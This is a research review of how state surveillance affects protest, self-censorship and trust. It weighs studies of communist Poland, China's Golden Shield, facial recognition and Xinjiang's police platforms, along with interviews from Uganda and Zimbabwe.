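The political scientists Hager and Krakowski reported in 2021 that protest in Upper Silesia, an industrial region in southern Poland, was more common where the communist secret police had more officers. In a correction, *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2024) acknowledged errors in one of their main tests, and the corrected version no longer clearly supports that claim.

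The data cover 297 municipalities, only 49 of which had a secret police officer at any time between 1945 and 1989. These officers recruited and supervised informers, so the number of officers serves as a measure of surveillance. The measure of protest is the 276 strikes up to 1986 recorded in the archives of Solidarność, the independent trade union founded in 1980.

They also measured something close to Scott's infrapolitics. The government expected people to do unpaid work on certain Saturdays, officially as volunteers. Many signed the attendance list and then did nothing. Officials recorded the value of the work, and the two researchers treated a low value per head between 1975 and 1979 as a sign of sabotage.

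In a simple comparison, each additional officer was associated with 0.16 standard deviations more protest, after accounting for lasting differences between municipalities and for changes that affected the whole region in a given year. Each additional officer was also associated with 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage. But the police may have posted officers where they expected strikes, which would produce the same link with protest even if surveillance had no effect on it.

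The assignment of priests to towns offers a way around this problem. From 1946 the secret police pressed Catholic priests into spying, often choosing men who drank or had quarrelled with their bishops. These priests passed on what they heard in confession, and the police used it to blackmail parishioners into becoming informers. The Church assigned priests mostly to fill vacancies, and had made most of these appointments before the recruitment began. A town could therefore get a corruptible priest by bad luck, whether or not it was rebellious. Towns whose priests spied in the 1950s still had more secret police than other towns decades later.

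The first step of the calculation uses the spying priests to predict the number of officers in each municipality, and the second relates that predicted number to protest or sabotage. Both steps should allow for other differences between municipalities, such as wealth and ethnic diversity, but the 2021 article did so only in the first. The table gives the estimated effect of one more officer, in standard deviations, from the correction by Hager and Krakowski.

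| Allowance for other differences | Effect on protest | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | −0.16 |
| First step only, as published in 2021 | 0.15 | −0.13 |
| Both steps | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Both steps, with the controls they had meant to use | 0.04 | −0.21 |

The corrected figures for protest are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.14, so they cannot be distinguished from zero. Hager and Krakowski rightly point out that the corrected test has few observations and that they have other evidence for a rise, but the simple comparison has the problem that using the priests was meant to solve. The reduction in sabotage remained after the correction, contrary to Scott's expectation that low-profile resistance would outlast open politics.

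To explain why surveillance might increase protest, the two researchers interviewed 20 people and analysed 62 testimonies by dissidents. They proposed two mechanisms. One is anger, since "furious" was the emotion the testimonies linked most strongly with being watched. The other is suspicion, which gave people a reason to prove they were not informers, most convincingly through open defiance. When Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice in 1977, its members suspected him of working for the police and accepted him only after he took part in a public hunger strike. A union leader at the Katowice steelworks answered similar rumours by publicly demanding that the plant's Communist managers resign.

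A students' association at the university in the same city went further and posted its members' names on notice boards. In briefings from the time, police acknowledged that their informers there became less useful. An informer has little to add about a group that publishes its plans, so the students could organise without an offstage space. But this required people willing to be named, and the testimonies come from people who became dissidents. Friends of one of them said that fear had paralysed him after his first encounters with the secret police, and that he gave up union work entirely. Others who reacted the same way earlier on probably left no testimony.

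The two researchers' explanation for the fall in sabotage is less convincing. They think protest leaders kept their members disciplined to deny the government an excuse for violence. Solidarność did discipline its members this way, but it was founded in 1980 and the sabotage figures end in 1979. A simpler explanation is that people worked harder on Saturdays when more police were about. The researchers doubt this partly because sabotage was also lower where officers had no instructions to look for it, but workers would hardly have known the officers' instructions.

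### Secret police in 111 countries

*Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024) compares whole countries instead of towns. It records whether each of 111 non-democratic countries had a secret police force in each year from 1962 to 2010, and compares this with a protest index that combines eight datasets. To count as secret police, a force had to target political opponents, answer directly to the ruler, keep its members and operations secret, specialise in political intelligence, and use violent methods such as torture and arbitrary arrest.

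Protest was 0.27 points lower on the index when a country had such a force than when it did not. Choulis and colleagues note that this difference is larger than the fall in protest in South Africa after the first multiparty elections in 1994. The estimate was less precise when they compared only years under the same regime, so much of the evidence comes from changes of regime, when many other things also change.

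The definition also makes it hard to tell what surveillance contributed, because a force that tortures people can frighten a population without listening to many conversations. Repression also sometimes increases dissent. Choulis and colleagues cite Steinert and Dworschak, who found that political imprisonment in East Germany led to more protest.

The cross-national result does not rule out the pattern first reported for Upper Silesia. A secret police force could reduce protest across a country while the remaining protests happen mainly in the towns where it has the most officers. The result conflicts more directly with a second analysis by the researchers who studied Poland, which measured surveillance in each country from the US State Department's human rights reports and found that more surveillance went together with more protest. But diplomats probably write more about surveillance in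 countries where protests have attracted attention. Choulis and colleagues recorded whether a secret police force existed at all, which is less open to this problem.

### Xu's theory: arrests in place of welfare

The political scientist Xu argued in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) that better surveillance changes how a dictatorship treats its whole population, including people who never criticise it. Kuran had focused on citizens who do not know how many others oppose the regime. Xu added that rulers do not know who opposes them, and asked what they would do if they found out.

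In a hypothetical county, ten people are ready to organise a protest and a thousand discontented people would join one. A protest needs both groups. Jailing the ten organisers would cost the ruler little, but he does not know who they are. So he pays for pensions, clinics and farm support for everybody, which satisfies enough of the thousand that the organisers have few people to lead. Once surveillance gives him a good chance of finding the ten, jailing them costs him less than keeping the thousand content.

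Xu calls this a trade-off between targeted repression and co-optation, or giving people benefits in return for their support or acquiescence. The theory implies that rulers with better surveillance make more targeted arrests and provide less general welfare. It applies to fairly stable dictatorships without large oil or mineral revenues, since a very rich ruler could afford both.

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, which China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. One database listed people the police considered a possible threat to stability. If someone on the list wanted to petition higher officials about a grievance and booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Other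 software searched websites and forums for signs of unrest and helped police identify who had written a post. The second phase added street cameras, which the police later combined with facial recognition.

The project reached different places at different times. Xu compared counties in about 40 prefectures that had finished the first phase by 2005 with counties in about 280 others (a prefecture is the level of government above the county). Security spending had followed similar trends in both groups until then. Afterwards, counties with a finished system spent 11.6% more on security. A calculation that accounted for each county's earlier spending gave 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

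Xu identified the prefectures that finished early from a list of police bureaus that the ministry commended in 2006 for excellent work on the project. Police who were good at finishing a national project may also have been good at obtaining money, whether or not their surveillance improved. The spending data also end in 2007, only two years after the first phase.

The second phase, in which the ministry and provincial governments tested street cameras in about 660 counties, gives stronger evidence. The tests ran in waves that finished in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners using 4,531 usable records of detentions between 2006 and 2017, from a database kept by a US congressional commission. The average was 0.13 a year, and counties with cameras detained about 0.1 more than other counties. The increase remained when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where political arrests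 are unusually common.

By 2017 the difference between counties with and without pilot cameras had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from surveillance, but has no data to tell which. If people learned to hide, critics are still talking somewhere the cameras do not reach, rather than sitting in prison.

The database contains only detentions that outside groups heard about. It also cannot show whether the police chose the right people, the problem Anastasopoulos and Lian stress. Of the recorded arrests, 82% were for offences such as association, speech or spreading information. These activities can help people coordinate, but not everyone who posts a complaint would have organised a protest.

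The evidence on welfare is mixed. After the first phase, counties with a finished system increased their welfare spending by about 31 million yuan less than other counties, and their security spending by about 29 million yuan more. In the second phase, hospital beds fell by 2.4% relative to other counties, but Xu found no clear difference in welfare centres or school enrolment. Xu also treats lower output of grain, cotton and oil crops as a sign that local governments were giving farmers less support. This is a weak measure because harvests depend on much more than the county budget. For example, the pilot counties may have been losing farmland to construction faster than other counties.

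### Facial recognition and unrest

More arrests do not necessarily mean less unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether unrest fell in places where Chinese police had bought facial recognition. They matched contracts between local governments and facial recognition companies to 9,267 political events between 2014 and 2020. The events came from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. Only about a quarter of the events in their local data were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to start a boycott.

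A one standard deviation rise in unrest in a prefecture led police to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition technology in the next quarter. Since unrest in one quarter also makes unrest in the next more likely, a simple comparison could make it look as though facial recognition caused unrest.

Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by using the weather, which can affect unrest by causing hardship or by making it easier or harder to attend a protest or deploy police. They started with 18 weather measures and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. Many of these combinations also included whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day, because thunder can affect a protest only if someone has planned one.

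Weather that favoured unrest produced less of it in prefectures where police had already bought more facial recognition. A stock of facial recognition one standard deviation larger reduced the effect of such weather, though not unrest as a whole, by about a quarter. If favourable weather would otherwise have brought four extra events, it brought about three. A similar increase in the combined stock of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras reduced the effect by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

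One objection is that places that buy new technology may simply have better governments. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the test with purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no clear reduction in unrest. This gives their case some support, but the police estimate is fairly imprecise, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance could explain the difference between the two estimates.

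The reliance on news coverage is another weakness. If governments that invest in surveillance also keep unrest out of the news, facial recognition will seem more effective than it is. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats. The contracts are also an imperfect measure of facial recognition purchases, because the list of companies includes makers of other equipment, such as the camera manufacturer Hikvision.

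In the year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer officers and put a larger share of recruits into desk jobs instead of patrols. Lian argues that autocrats depend on enforcers who may refuse to act. A government that needs fewer patrol officers has fewer people who might refuse, although it still needs someone to make the arrests.

Police purchases also paid for further development of the technology. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including commercial products. But Beraja and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI, at least not "yet".

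The study could not establish how the technology reduced unrest. Police may have recognised people at one protest and stopped them from joining the next, or people may have stayed at home because they expected the police to recognise them. Either way, cameras in public places mainly affect whether people gather. They do not record friends criticising the government in a flat, though the risk of being recognised on the way there may put the friends off meeting.

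### Why Poland and China may differ

The difference between Poland and China may be smaller than the original Polish article suggested. The corrected Polish estimate for protest is close to zero, and the simple comparison may reflect police reinforcing places after unrest, as Beraja and colleagues observed in China. No one has measured the same thing in both countries. The Polish figures cover strikes, while the Chinese ones cover arrests and the unrest that follows certain kinds of weather.

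If surveillance did provoke people in Poland, one reason may be that they could see it. The secret police tried to hide their work but did it badly. At a student conference in 1989, participants noticed an agent taking photographs, handed him a card with the names and pictures of everyone in the local students' association, and escorted him to the door. By contrast, a Chinese petitioner who cannot get to Beijing has no agent to confront and may never learn that buying a ticket alerted the police.

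Informers also created suspicion between friends, which gave Poles a reason to prove their loyalty to each other. Cameras do not create the same suspicion. The researchers who studied Poland thought that digital surveillance would provoke less resistance for both reasons. Xu has since compared people's reactions to digital and in-person surveillance in a survey experiment. The researchers also thought that people could avoid digital surveillance by staying offline, but that does little to avoid police cameras in the street and identity checks at the station. China also still uses human informers, as the political scientist Minxin Pei has documented.

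The other large difference is that Poland had Solidarność, while China allows no independent trade unions. In 1981 about 26% of Upper Silesians belonged to Solidarność, so an angry worker could join an organisation with experience of running strikes. Xu's theory is about rulers who find the few organisers before they have built an organisation, which the Polish police could no longer do by 1981.

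## Experiments and surveys on self-censorship and trust

A chilling effect is a drop in lawful or harmless speech and association caused by the belief that someone is watching. Comparisons between counties could reveal it only indirectly, so other researchers have used more direct methods. Some compare what people read or post before and after news of surveillance, some run experiments in which only some participants read about surveillance, and some interview people whom the state has watched.

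### Measuring what people did not say

The legal scholar Daniel Solove pointed out that nobody can observe what people would have said without surveillance, so the main evidence of a chilling effect is often a person's own word that she kept quiet out of fear. A court that accepts her word lets anyone prove a chilling effect by claiming one, but firmer evidence is often impossible to produce. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) quote this argument in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* and think it helps explain why courts give this harm so little weight. Stevens, Fussey and colleagues (2023) report in *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* that American judges have dismissed such claims as subjective or speculative.

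Fear also distorts what people tell researchers. Suppose a survey asks people whether they would criticise the mayor online, but first tells half of them that the police read such posts. Someone already too frightened to admit wanting to criticise the mayor will say no with or without the warning, so the survey finds no effect on the person surveillance has affected most. In a heavily watched country, such an experiment measures only the extra fear its wording adds among people who still answer candidly. Other people do not take part at all. Several people whom Stevens and colleagues hoped to interview in Zimbabwe declined or did not reply, and the researchers concluded that research on chilling effects is partly subject to those effects.

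One way around the problem is to ask about somebody else. In a mid-2023 online experiment in mainland China, 4,507 people read a story about the daily life of a fictional character, Xiao Zhang. The story either left out surveillance, described surveillance of everyone, or described surveillance of Xiao Zhang personally. It treated censorship in the same three ways, making nine versions. Participants said how they would feel in Xiao Zhang's place, then gave their opinion of the government's actual digital policies.

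All eight versions that mentioned surveillance or censorship made people feel less happy, and five also made them feel clearly less secure. Negative feelings such as anger and helplessness rose clearly in only three versions, all of which included surveillance aimed personally at the character, Xiao Zhang. Opinions also worsened much more when the question was about Xiao Zhang's situation than when it was about real life, where most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. This gap may exist because people hid their true opinions about real life (preference falsification), found ways to justify the policies they live with, or thought their own lives were less closely watched than Xiao Zhang's.

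### Wikipedia readers and Hong Kong Twitter users

Records of what people do online avoid this problem, because nobody has to answer a question. In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed the scale of online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately and significantly, according to research by Penney that Daymude and colleagues cite. Daymude and colleagues consider this a good example of surveillance alone changing behavior, because people learned that the government was watching more than they had thought, while the law and the punishments stayed the same.

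The fall was in private reading, which is neither public speech nor talk among confidants. It matters for dissent because people who avoid a subject have less to say about it to their friends. As Murray and colleagues object, however, such counts show that people look up fewer things that might seem suspicious, but show little about what else changes in their lives.

In *Self-Censorship Under Law*, Wang and Mayer (2022) used 7 million tweets by Hong Kong users to study how public speech changed after the national security law of 2020. Hong Kong users were over a third more likely than a randomly sampled control group to delete their accounts or restrict who could see them, and more than twice as likely to delete old posts. They also posted less about topics that censors suppress in mainland China, and this decline was still growing when the study ended.

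The deletions are a response to the risk that a tweet can come to the attention of the police years later, under a law passed after it was written. Scott's tavern-goers rarely faced this risk, because what they said over a drink left no record unless an informer remembered it. Deleting a tweet helps only if nobody has kept a copy, and Wang and Mayer themselves drew partly on snapshots of Twitter that other researchers had saved.

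The figures reflect the law's harsher punishments as well as any fear of surveillance. They also do not show that people stopped talking, since someone who restricts an account can still write to approved followers and may be continuing the conversation in private.

### Informers compared with online monitoring

People share Scott's hidden transcript only with those they trust, and software that reads messages gives friends less reason to suspect one another than an informer does. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu tested whether digital surveillance could therefore deter people from protesting while damaging trust less than informers do.

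In March 2019, interviewers approached 539 students in the dining halls and on the roads of two universities in northern and western China. They used paper questionnaires because students might have censored themselves in an online survey about online surveillance. Each respondent read about a university that forced students out of a new dormitory into an old one with bad living conditions and refused to refund the price difference. The students in the story were considering a petition to the Ministry of Education. Respondents also read that a larger petition was more likely to succeed, but that those who joined risked interrogation and a demerit on their record.

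The story then continued in one of three ways. In the first, the university used students who informed on each other for personal gain. In the second, it monitored students online without informers. In the third, it did not know who was taking part. The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading this part. For each surveillance version, the table shows how students' answers changed compared with those of students who read the version without surveillance.

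| Outcome | Average answer | Effect of informers | Effect of online monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in students in the same hall (0–10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0–10) | 5.2 | −1.4 | No clear change |
| Expected share of the hall that would join | 43.7% | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |
| Own willingness to join (1–4) | 2.3 | No clear change | −0.28 |
| Willingness to complain online (1–4) | 2.5 | No clear change | Fell |
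| Willingness to complain to fellow students (1–4) | 3.2 | No clear change | No clear change |

Online monitoring damaged trust less than half as much as informers did, but it still made students less willing to join an online petition. The evidence that informers deterred them is weaker, because informers clearly reduced students' own willingness to join, and to complain to each other, only when Xu used a different statistical model. Xu suggests that students thought they could hide the petition from the people around them.

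Online monitoring had almost no effect on complaining to fellow students, the closest thing in the experiment to offstage talk. That is encouraging, but nothing in the story suggested that the university could hear a conversation in a dormitory. Fellow students are also a wider circle than the close confidants Scott had in mind.

The fall in expected turnout may matter more than the fall in trust. Suppose a student will sign only if at least 40% of the hall does. She will sign if she expects 43.7% to do so, but not if online monitoring lowers her estimate by 15.8 points, to about 28%, even if she trusts everyone in the hall as much as before. This example follows Kuran's idea of a threshold, and Xu's further analysis supports it. The change in expected turnout explained part of the fall in willingness to join, while the change in trust explained almost none. The analysis assumes that Xu accounted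 for everything else that affects both a student's expectations and her willingness, which is hard to guarantee. If the analysis is right, online monitoring can prevent a protest even when it leaves friendships largely intact.

The trust figures should be read with some caution. Students who have just read that people in their hall inform for personal gain have good reason to trust them less, so the wording of the story produced some of the difference. To check whether answering twice affected the results, Xu had 186 other students answer the questions only once, after reading about surveillance. Trust was the only outcome that differed systematically between the two designs. Xu thinks students considered the question more carefully when they answered it twice, but the difference may also mean that the size of the effect depends on how researchers ask about trust.

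Xu looked for evidence outside universities in a national survey that was under way when explosions at a warehouse in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people on 12 August 2015. Censorship on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, then increased about tenfold. Xu compared internet users interviewed shortly before the explosions with those interviewed shortly after. The later group was less likely to think that the law protected people's right to criticise the government publicly, and more likely to expect the government to obstruct petitions. Trust in other people did not clearly differ between the groups.

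This fits the student experiment, but the explosions could have shaken people's confidence in the government without making them feel watched. Approval of the government also fell, which Xu attributes to the accident itself. However, the effects on views of free speech and petitioning were stronger in provinces where more counties had taken part in the police camera programme, which supports the surveillance explanation. Even so, the survey recorded what people thought they were allowed to say in public, not what they said.

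### What people will accept

Xu argues that people mind digital surveillance less because no person intrudes on their lives. But in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) found that people's objections also depend on what the technology records. In two online experiments in spring 2023, 1,049 and 1,084 Chinese internet users rated four kinds of monitoring from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). Cameras in public places averaged about 3.35 and cameras in residential compounds about 3.30. Support fell to about 2.7 for tracking people's location through their phones, and to about 2.2 for analysing their phone activity, including conversations on the messaging app WeChat.

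All participants read that surveillance helps to catch criminals and control epidemics. Some also read about one or both of two additional state uses: collecting data on citizens' daily lives and suppressing dissent. The examples of repression came from Chinese state media. Officials had used pandemic health codes, which could restrict a person's movements, to stop people withdrawing money from their bank accounts, and had used cameras to monitor property owners who were collectively defending their rights. Reading about both of these additional uses reduced support for public cameras by 4% and for the analysis of phone use by 12.6%.

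Participants objected most strongly to monitoring that reaches private conversations. Chen and Zhan see a "resistance threshold" between cameras and phones, but they measured disapproval on a questionnaire rather than resistance. They also checked for self-censorship by comparing how often people avoided political questions with how often they avoided harmless ones. Adjusting for this barely changed the results, though the check would miss anyone who answered the political questions dishonestly.

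People can object only to surveillance they know about. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) studied local systems that reward and punish citizens according to how trustworthy officials consider them. In an experiment with 750 students, some read about the punishment of a citizen who had criticised the government. This reduced their support for the systems by 12%, from an average of 7.5 out of 10, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*, a summary by SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University. Reading about the system's role in keeping order did not increase support. Most Chinese citizens hear little about the repressive side, since only 2.8% of 646 state media reports on social credit were negative.

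The same research suggests that digital surveillance can damage trust between friends even without informers. In a separate survey of 2,028 internet users, 62% said they would see a friend with a low score differently or would hesitate to think well of them. At least ten local governments had rules for punishing petitioners and protesters through their systems, so a critic there might lose friends as well as access to trains or loans. The loss of friends remains a guess, because the survey question was hypothetical and most local systems did little more than share data between agencies.

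None of these experiments varied whether a person or an AI system did the watching. In 2019 a student could reasonably assume that nobody had time to read most of what she wrote to her friends. She could not rely on that if an AI system read all of it, so students' answers from 2019 may understate how they would react now.

The experiments also measure participants' reactions within minutes of reading a text, and those reactions may not last. In a separate study of two pilot surveillance projects in China, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring makes people more obedient in everyday matters, but that the effect weakens as people get used to being monitored and reconsider the risk of breaking a rule. If AI helped the authorities act on more of what they record, people would have less reason to think the risk was small.

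### Activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe

Murray and colleagues interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe who had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected that they had. Most were activists, opposition politicians or journalists. Stevens and colleagues appear to use the same 12 Zimbabwean interviews, so their article adds detail but does not independently confirm the findings.

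Some interviewees still voiced criticism in public but hid its meaning or its source. A Ugandan who used to criticise the government plainly on television toned it down after station owners became afraid, and now had to "talk in parables". A well-known Zimbabwean said that about a third of the material they tweeted came from other people, including some in government, who were afraid to share it themselves.

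The damage to private life was harder to work around. One Zimbabwean activist had a relationship with a man who used a false name and would not let her see his identity documents. When he once phoned to ask whether she was going to a demonstration, she told him she was busy at home. She went, saw him there, and realised he was watching her for the state. Afterwards, when she was out drinking with friends, she would leave without saying goodbye because she felt someone was always watching. Another activist had withdrawn from relatives whose political loyalties were unclear. In Uganda, an interviewee said people were afraid to say some things even in meetings.

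Suspicion also limited how many people activists could organise. The woman who had discovered the agent said that her group had given up on large demonstrations and now held small ones with trusted friends. They no longer dared to recruit strangers. Other people also avoided the activists. A Ugandan interviewee said that even embassies kept contact to a minimum because they thought the activists were putting them at risk.

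In Zimbabwe, digital surveillance and the use of informers largely overlap. Labour is cheap, so the state can pay people to join private WhatsApp groups and report what they read. One interviewee's uncle shared a mock prayer about the former president in a group of trusted friends, which he would never have done in a pub or a church. Someone in the group reported him, and the police arrested him. Encryption does not protect against a group member who takes a screenshot. Xu's students read about informers and online monitoring as alternatives, but these Zimbabweans faced both in the same conversation, and the monitoring damaged their trust in one another.

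Zimbabwean activists also have reason to fear torture and abduction, so the interviews cannot show how much surveillance alone would have changed their lives. Stevens and colleagues review research from Britain and the United States which suggests that much milder threats can also damage trust. Muslim students in the United States censored their political conversations for fear of police informers. After undercover officers infiltrated their groups, British environmental activists came to question every relationship, although they did not give up activism altogether. Studies of active campaigners will tend to find such persistence, because people driven out of politics by surveillance are much harder to find and less likely to agree to an interview.

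## Reports from states that watch speech, movement and homes

The Zimbabwean activists who gave up large demonstrations could still hold small ones with friends they trusted. After 2016 the Chinese government intruded further into private life in Xinjiang, a north-western region where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Police made people install software that searched their phones, officials stayed in family homes, and the authorities detained up to a million people in camps. In Russia, Iran and the rest of China, governments have intruded on fewer private places, and mostly by other means.

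Outsiders know about surveillance in Xinjiang from leaked files, police software that investigators reverse-engineered, and interviews with former residents and officials. This evidence can show how the surveillance works, such as what sets off an alert and what the police do next, but it is much weaker on how common each outcome was. A leaked list of detainees leaves out everyone the police questioned and let go, and people who managed to leave the region may differ from those who stayed.

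### How an alert in Xinjiang led to detention

China's government began its "Strike Hard" campaign in Xinjiang in 2014, after riots and several deadly attacks by Uyghurs, and describes its measures as a response to terrorism. One of the campaign's main tools is a police database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* analyses the app officials used to communicate with it. The platform tracked people's movements through their phones, identity cards and vehicles, and recorded how much electricity they used and when they bought petrol. It also drew on data from cameras, checkpoints, wifi sensors and parcel deliveries. Officials typed in other details, including people's blood types, bank accounts and relatives' phone numbers.

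Much of the platform seems to have followed simple rules. If the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, for example, the platform prompted officials to investigate. The app shows little sign of the "cybernetic brain" that one expert on Chinese security documents described, but Human Rights Watch did not have access to the central system, which may have done more complicated analysis.

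Local officials received alerts on their phones as "investigative missions". They questioned the person concerned, or sometimes a relative, and filled in a form. For unusual electricity use, the form listed explanations such as renovation, farming or new appliances, as well as "no explanation". Officials also checked phones for 51 suspicious tools, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get round internet blocks. They then had to say whether the police should investigate further. At a checkpoint, officers could receive an alert with instructions to hold someone for questioning or arrest them on the spot.

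A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin said an official phoned her mother and asked how long she had been using her phone number. Her mother said 11 years, and the official told her she was lying and it was seven. Frightened, she accidentally cut off the call, then used her son's identity card to get a new SIM card. Two days later the authorities detained them both for buying the card and using it to call Aylin.

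Secret bulletins from June 2017, obtained by the international consortium of investigative journalists ICIJ along with a manual for running the camps, contain rare figures on what followed such alerts. China's government called the documents fabrications, but a specialist in authenticating such papers judged them genuine. In one week, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. The table uses the breakdown in The Irish Times' *China Cables*.

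| What happened | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a camp | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not in any of these groups | 419 | 2% |

Officials in Xinjiang were willing to risk the backlash that Anastasopoulos and Lian expect from false positives. Their instructions were to detain anyone they could not clear of suspicion, and the camps gave them somewhere to hold those people. A government prepared to intern most of the people on a list has little need for the list to be accurate.

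Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) examines a list of over 2,000 people from one part of Aksu prefecture and the reasons officials gave for interning them. Officials held one woman for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from her sister's foreign number. Other reasons included studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off a phone and having "complex social ties". Officials cited terrorism or extremism in about one case in ten, and four in five of those people were on the list only because of a relative's alleged conduct or detention.

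Scott's second condition for free talk was company one could trust, but these rules made even that company dangerous. Officials were instructed through the app to investigate the relatives of anyone who got a new phone number, so even a loyal cousin could bring a person under investigation. Avoiding other people did not help, because "not socializing with neighbors" also counted as suspicious.

### Searching phones

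Police in Urumqi, the regional capital, forced residents to install an app called Jingwang Weishi. It used hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, to check the files on a phone against a police list of about 50,000 videos, recordings and pictures. This method can detect a copy of a known recording but not the meaning of a conversation.

Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) documents nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones over nine months in 2017 and 2018, or about one search per phone each month. The searches found flagged files on about 1,400 phones, roughly one in 860. Human Rights Watch stresses that 57% of the distinct files found were ordinary religious material, such as readings from the Quran, but only 12% of the flagged phones contained any of this material. Violent or gruesome content was on 42% of the flagged phones,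 and nearly half had files that Human Rights Watch could not identify.

Even searches that find little can make people afraid to use their phones, because nobody outside the police knows what is on the list. Nurmuhemmet, a former resident, said officers stopped his car, plugged in his phone and handed it back five minutes later. He never learned what they were looking for. Another Uyghur described a fellow detainee, aged 60, who had sent his daughter a recording of a religious teaching, which she passed to a friend. The father received six years in prison and the daughter three. Many former residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything substantial to relatives and neighbours.

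The authorities also targeted Zapya, an app that sends files directly between nearby phones without an internet connection and had let people share material largely unwatched. In one leaked bulletin, officials counted 1,869,100 Uyghur users and alleged that 32 of them, fewer than one in 50,000, had joined terrorist organisations. Using Zapya nevertheless appears among the reasons for detention in Aksu. In another bulletin, officials credited the removal of "harmful software" and other strict measures with curbing communication both within Xinjiang and with people abroad. They had an interest in reporting success, but the accounts of former residents also suggest that communication was curbed.

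### Officials in the family home

The Chinese government also sent people into homes to hear family conversations that the phone app could not pick up. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) traces how these visits grew. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials and state employees to visit and watch residents regularly. In December 2017 they mobilised more than a million to spend a week living in people's homes, mostly with Muslim families in the countryside. From early 2018 the visitors had to stay at least five days every two months, and Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse. The visitors recorded political views and religious practice, and reported anything unusual.

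In 2018, the anthropologist Darren Byler interviewed some of these visitors and their friends and family. The visitors called themselves "relatives" of the families they stayed with, and most belonged to China's Han majority. *Violent Paternalism* (Byler, 2018) describes how they tested their hosts. A visitor might offer a cigarette or a beer, hold out a hand to someone of the opposite sex, or bring minced meat for dumplings and wait to see whether anyone asked what kind it was. A manual advised visitors to bring sweets for the children and not to lecture straight away. It also instructed them to warn families that the state was monitoring all their calls and internet use, so lying about religion was pointless. Officials used the visitors' notes to help decide who went to a camp.

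Visits of five days every two months would leave a family alone for more than nine-tenths of the year, although families in one prefecture had to host officials for up to 14 days a month. But the visitors had instructions to question the children if the adults seemed to be hiding something. Parents who wanted to talk freely on other nights therefore had to hide their conversations from their own children, who might innocently repeat them. Few of Scott's examples involve a danger from within the household. Several Uyghurs told Byler that family and faith had been their last refuge.

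Byler also heard both transcripts, what people said in front of the visitors and what they said away from them. Village children greeted the visitors by shouting that they loved China and "Father Xi". One official's daughter insisted that her father was protecting villagers' feelings and that they treated him like family. When Byler repeated her claims to Uyghur contacts, they laughed. They said they would never trust such a man, but would act friendly because he might otherwise report them.

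Visits continued after someone was detained. The Strategist, a publication of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a neighbourhood committee that visited one detainee's family six times in a week to observe their behaviour and check whether they were emotionally stable.

### How close Xinjiang came to Scott's exception

The camps came closest to the combination of observation and isolation that Scott thought might change what people believe. The manual that ICIJ obtained required double-locked dormitories, video surveillance and a points system that scored each detainee's "ideological transformation" and helped determine when they could leave. Fear isolated people outside the camps too. Tursunay Ziavdun, who later spent 11 months in a camp, recalled that when people met, they talked only about the other being "still here".

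There is much less evidence that people came to believe what officials taught them. The Uyghurs Byler spoke to felt contempt as well as fear, and some families left the visitors' gifts unused in a corner of the house. One man worried that his sister-in-law would be sent to a camp because she still acted "a little bit defiant" in front of officials. But Byler quotes only a handful of Uyghurs, and anyone who had come to agree with the government would have had less reason to confide in a foreign anthropologist. Many people in Xinjiang seem to have had almost nowhere safe to talk for several years, but it is unknown whether a large number also changed their minds.

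Getting even this far took a great deal of human work. An official who handled IJOP alerts told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that there were too many to investigate properly. At first, the police detained anyone whom officials marked as suspicious. Later, the official and colleagues rarely marked anyone. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in his fields and, if he said yes, entered that in the app. "Everyone wants to leave," the official said. Scott would have recognised this as the foot-dragging of subordinates, though here it came from the people doing the watching. It is also an example of what Lian calls the last-mile problem.

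The same official said that local arrest quotas led them to "arrest people randomly", including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. The technology therefore cannot explain every detention in the camps. Without the camps, an alert about someone's electricity meter would have been much less frightening.

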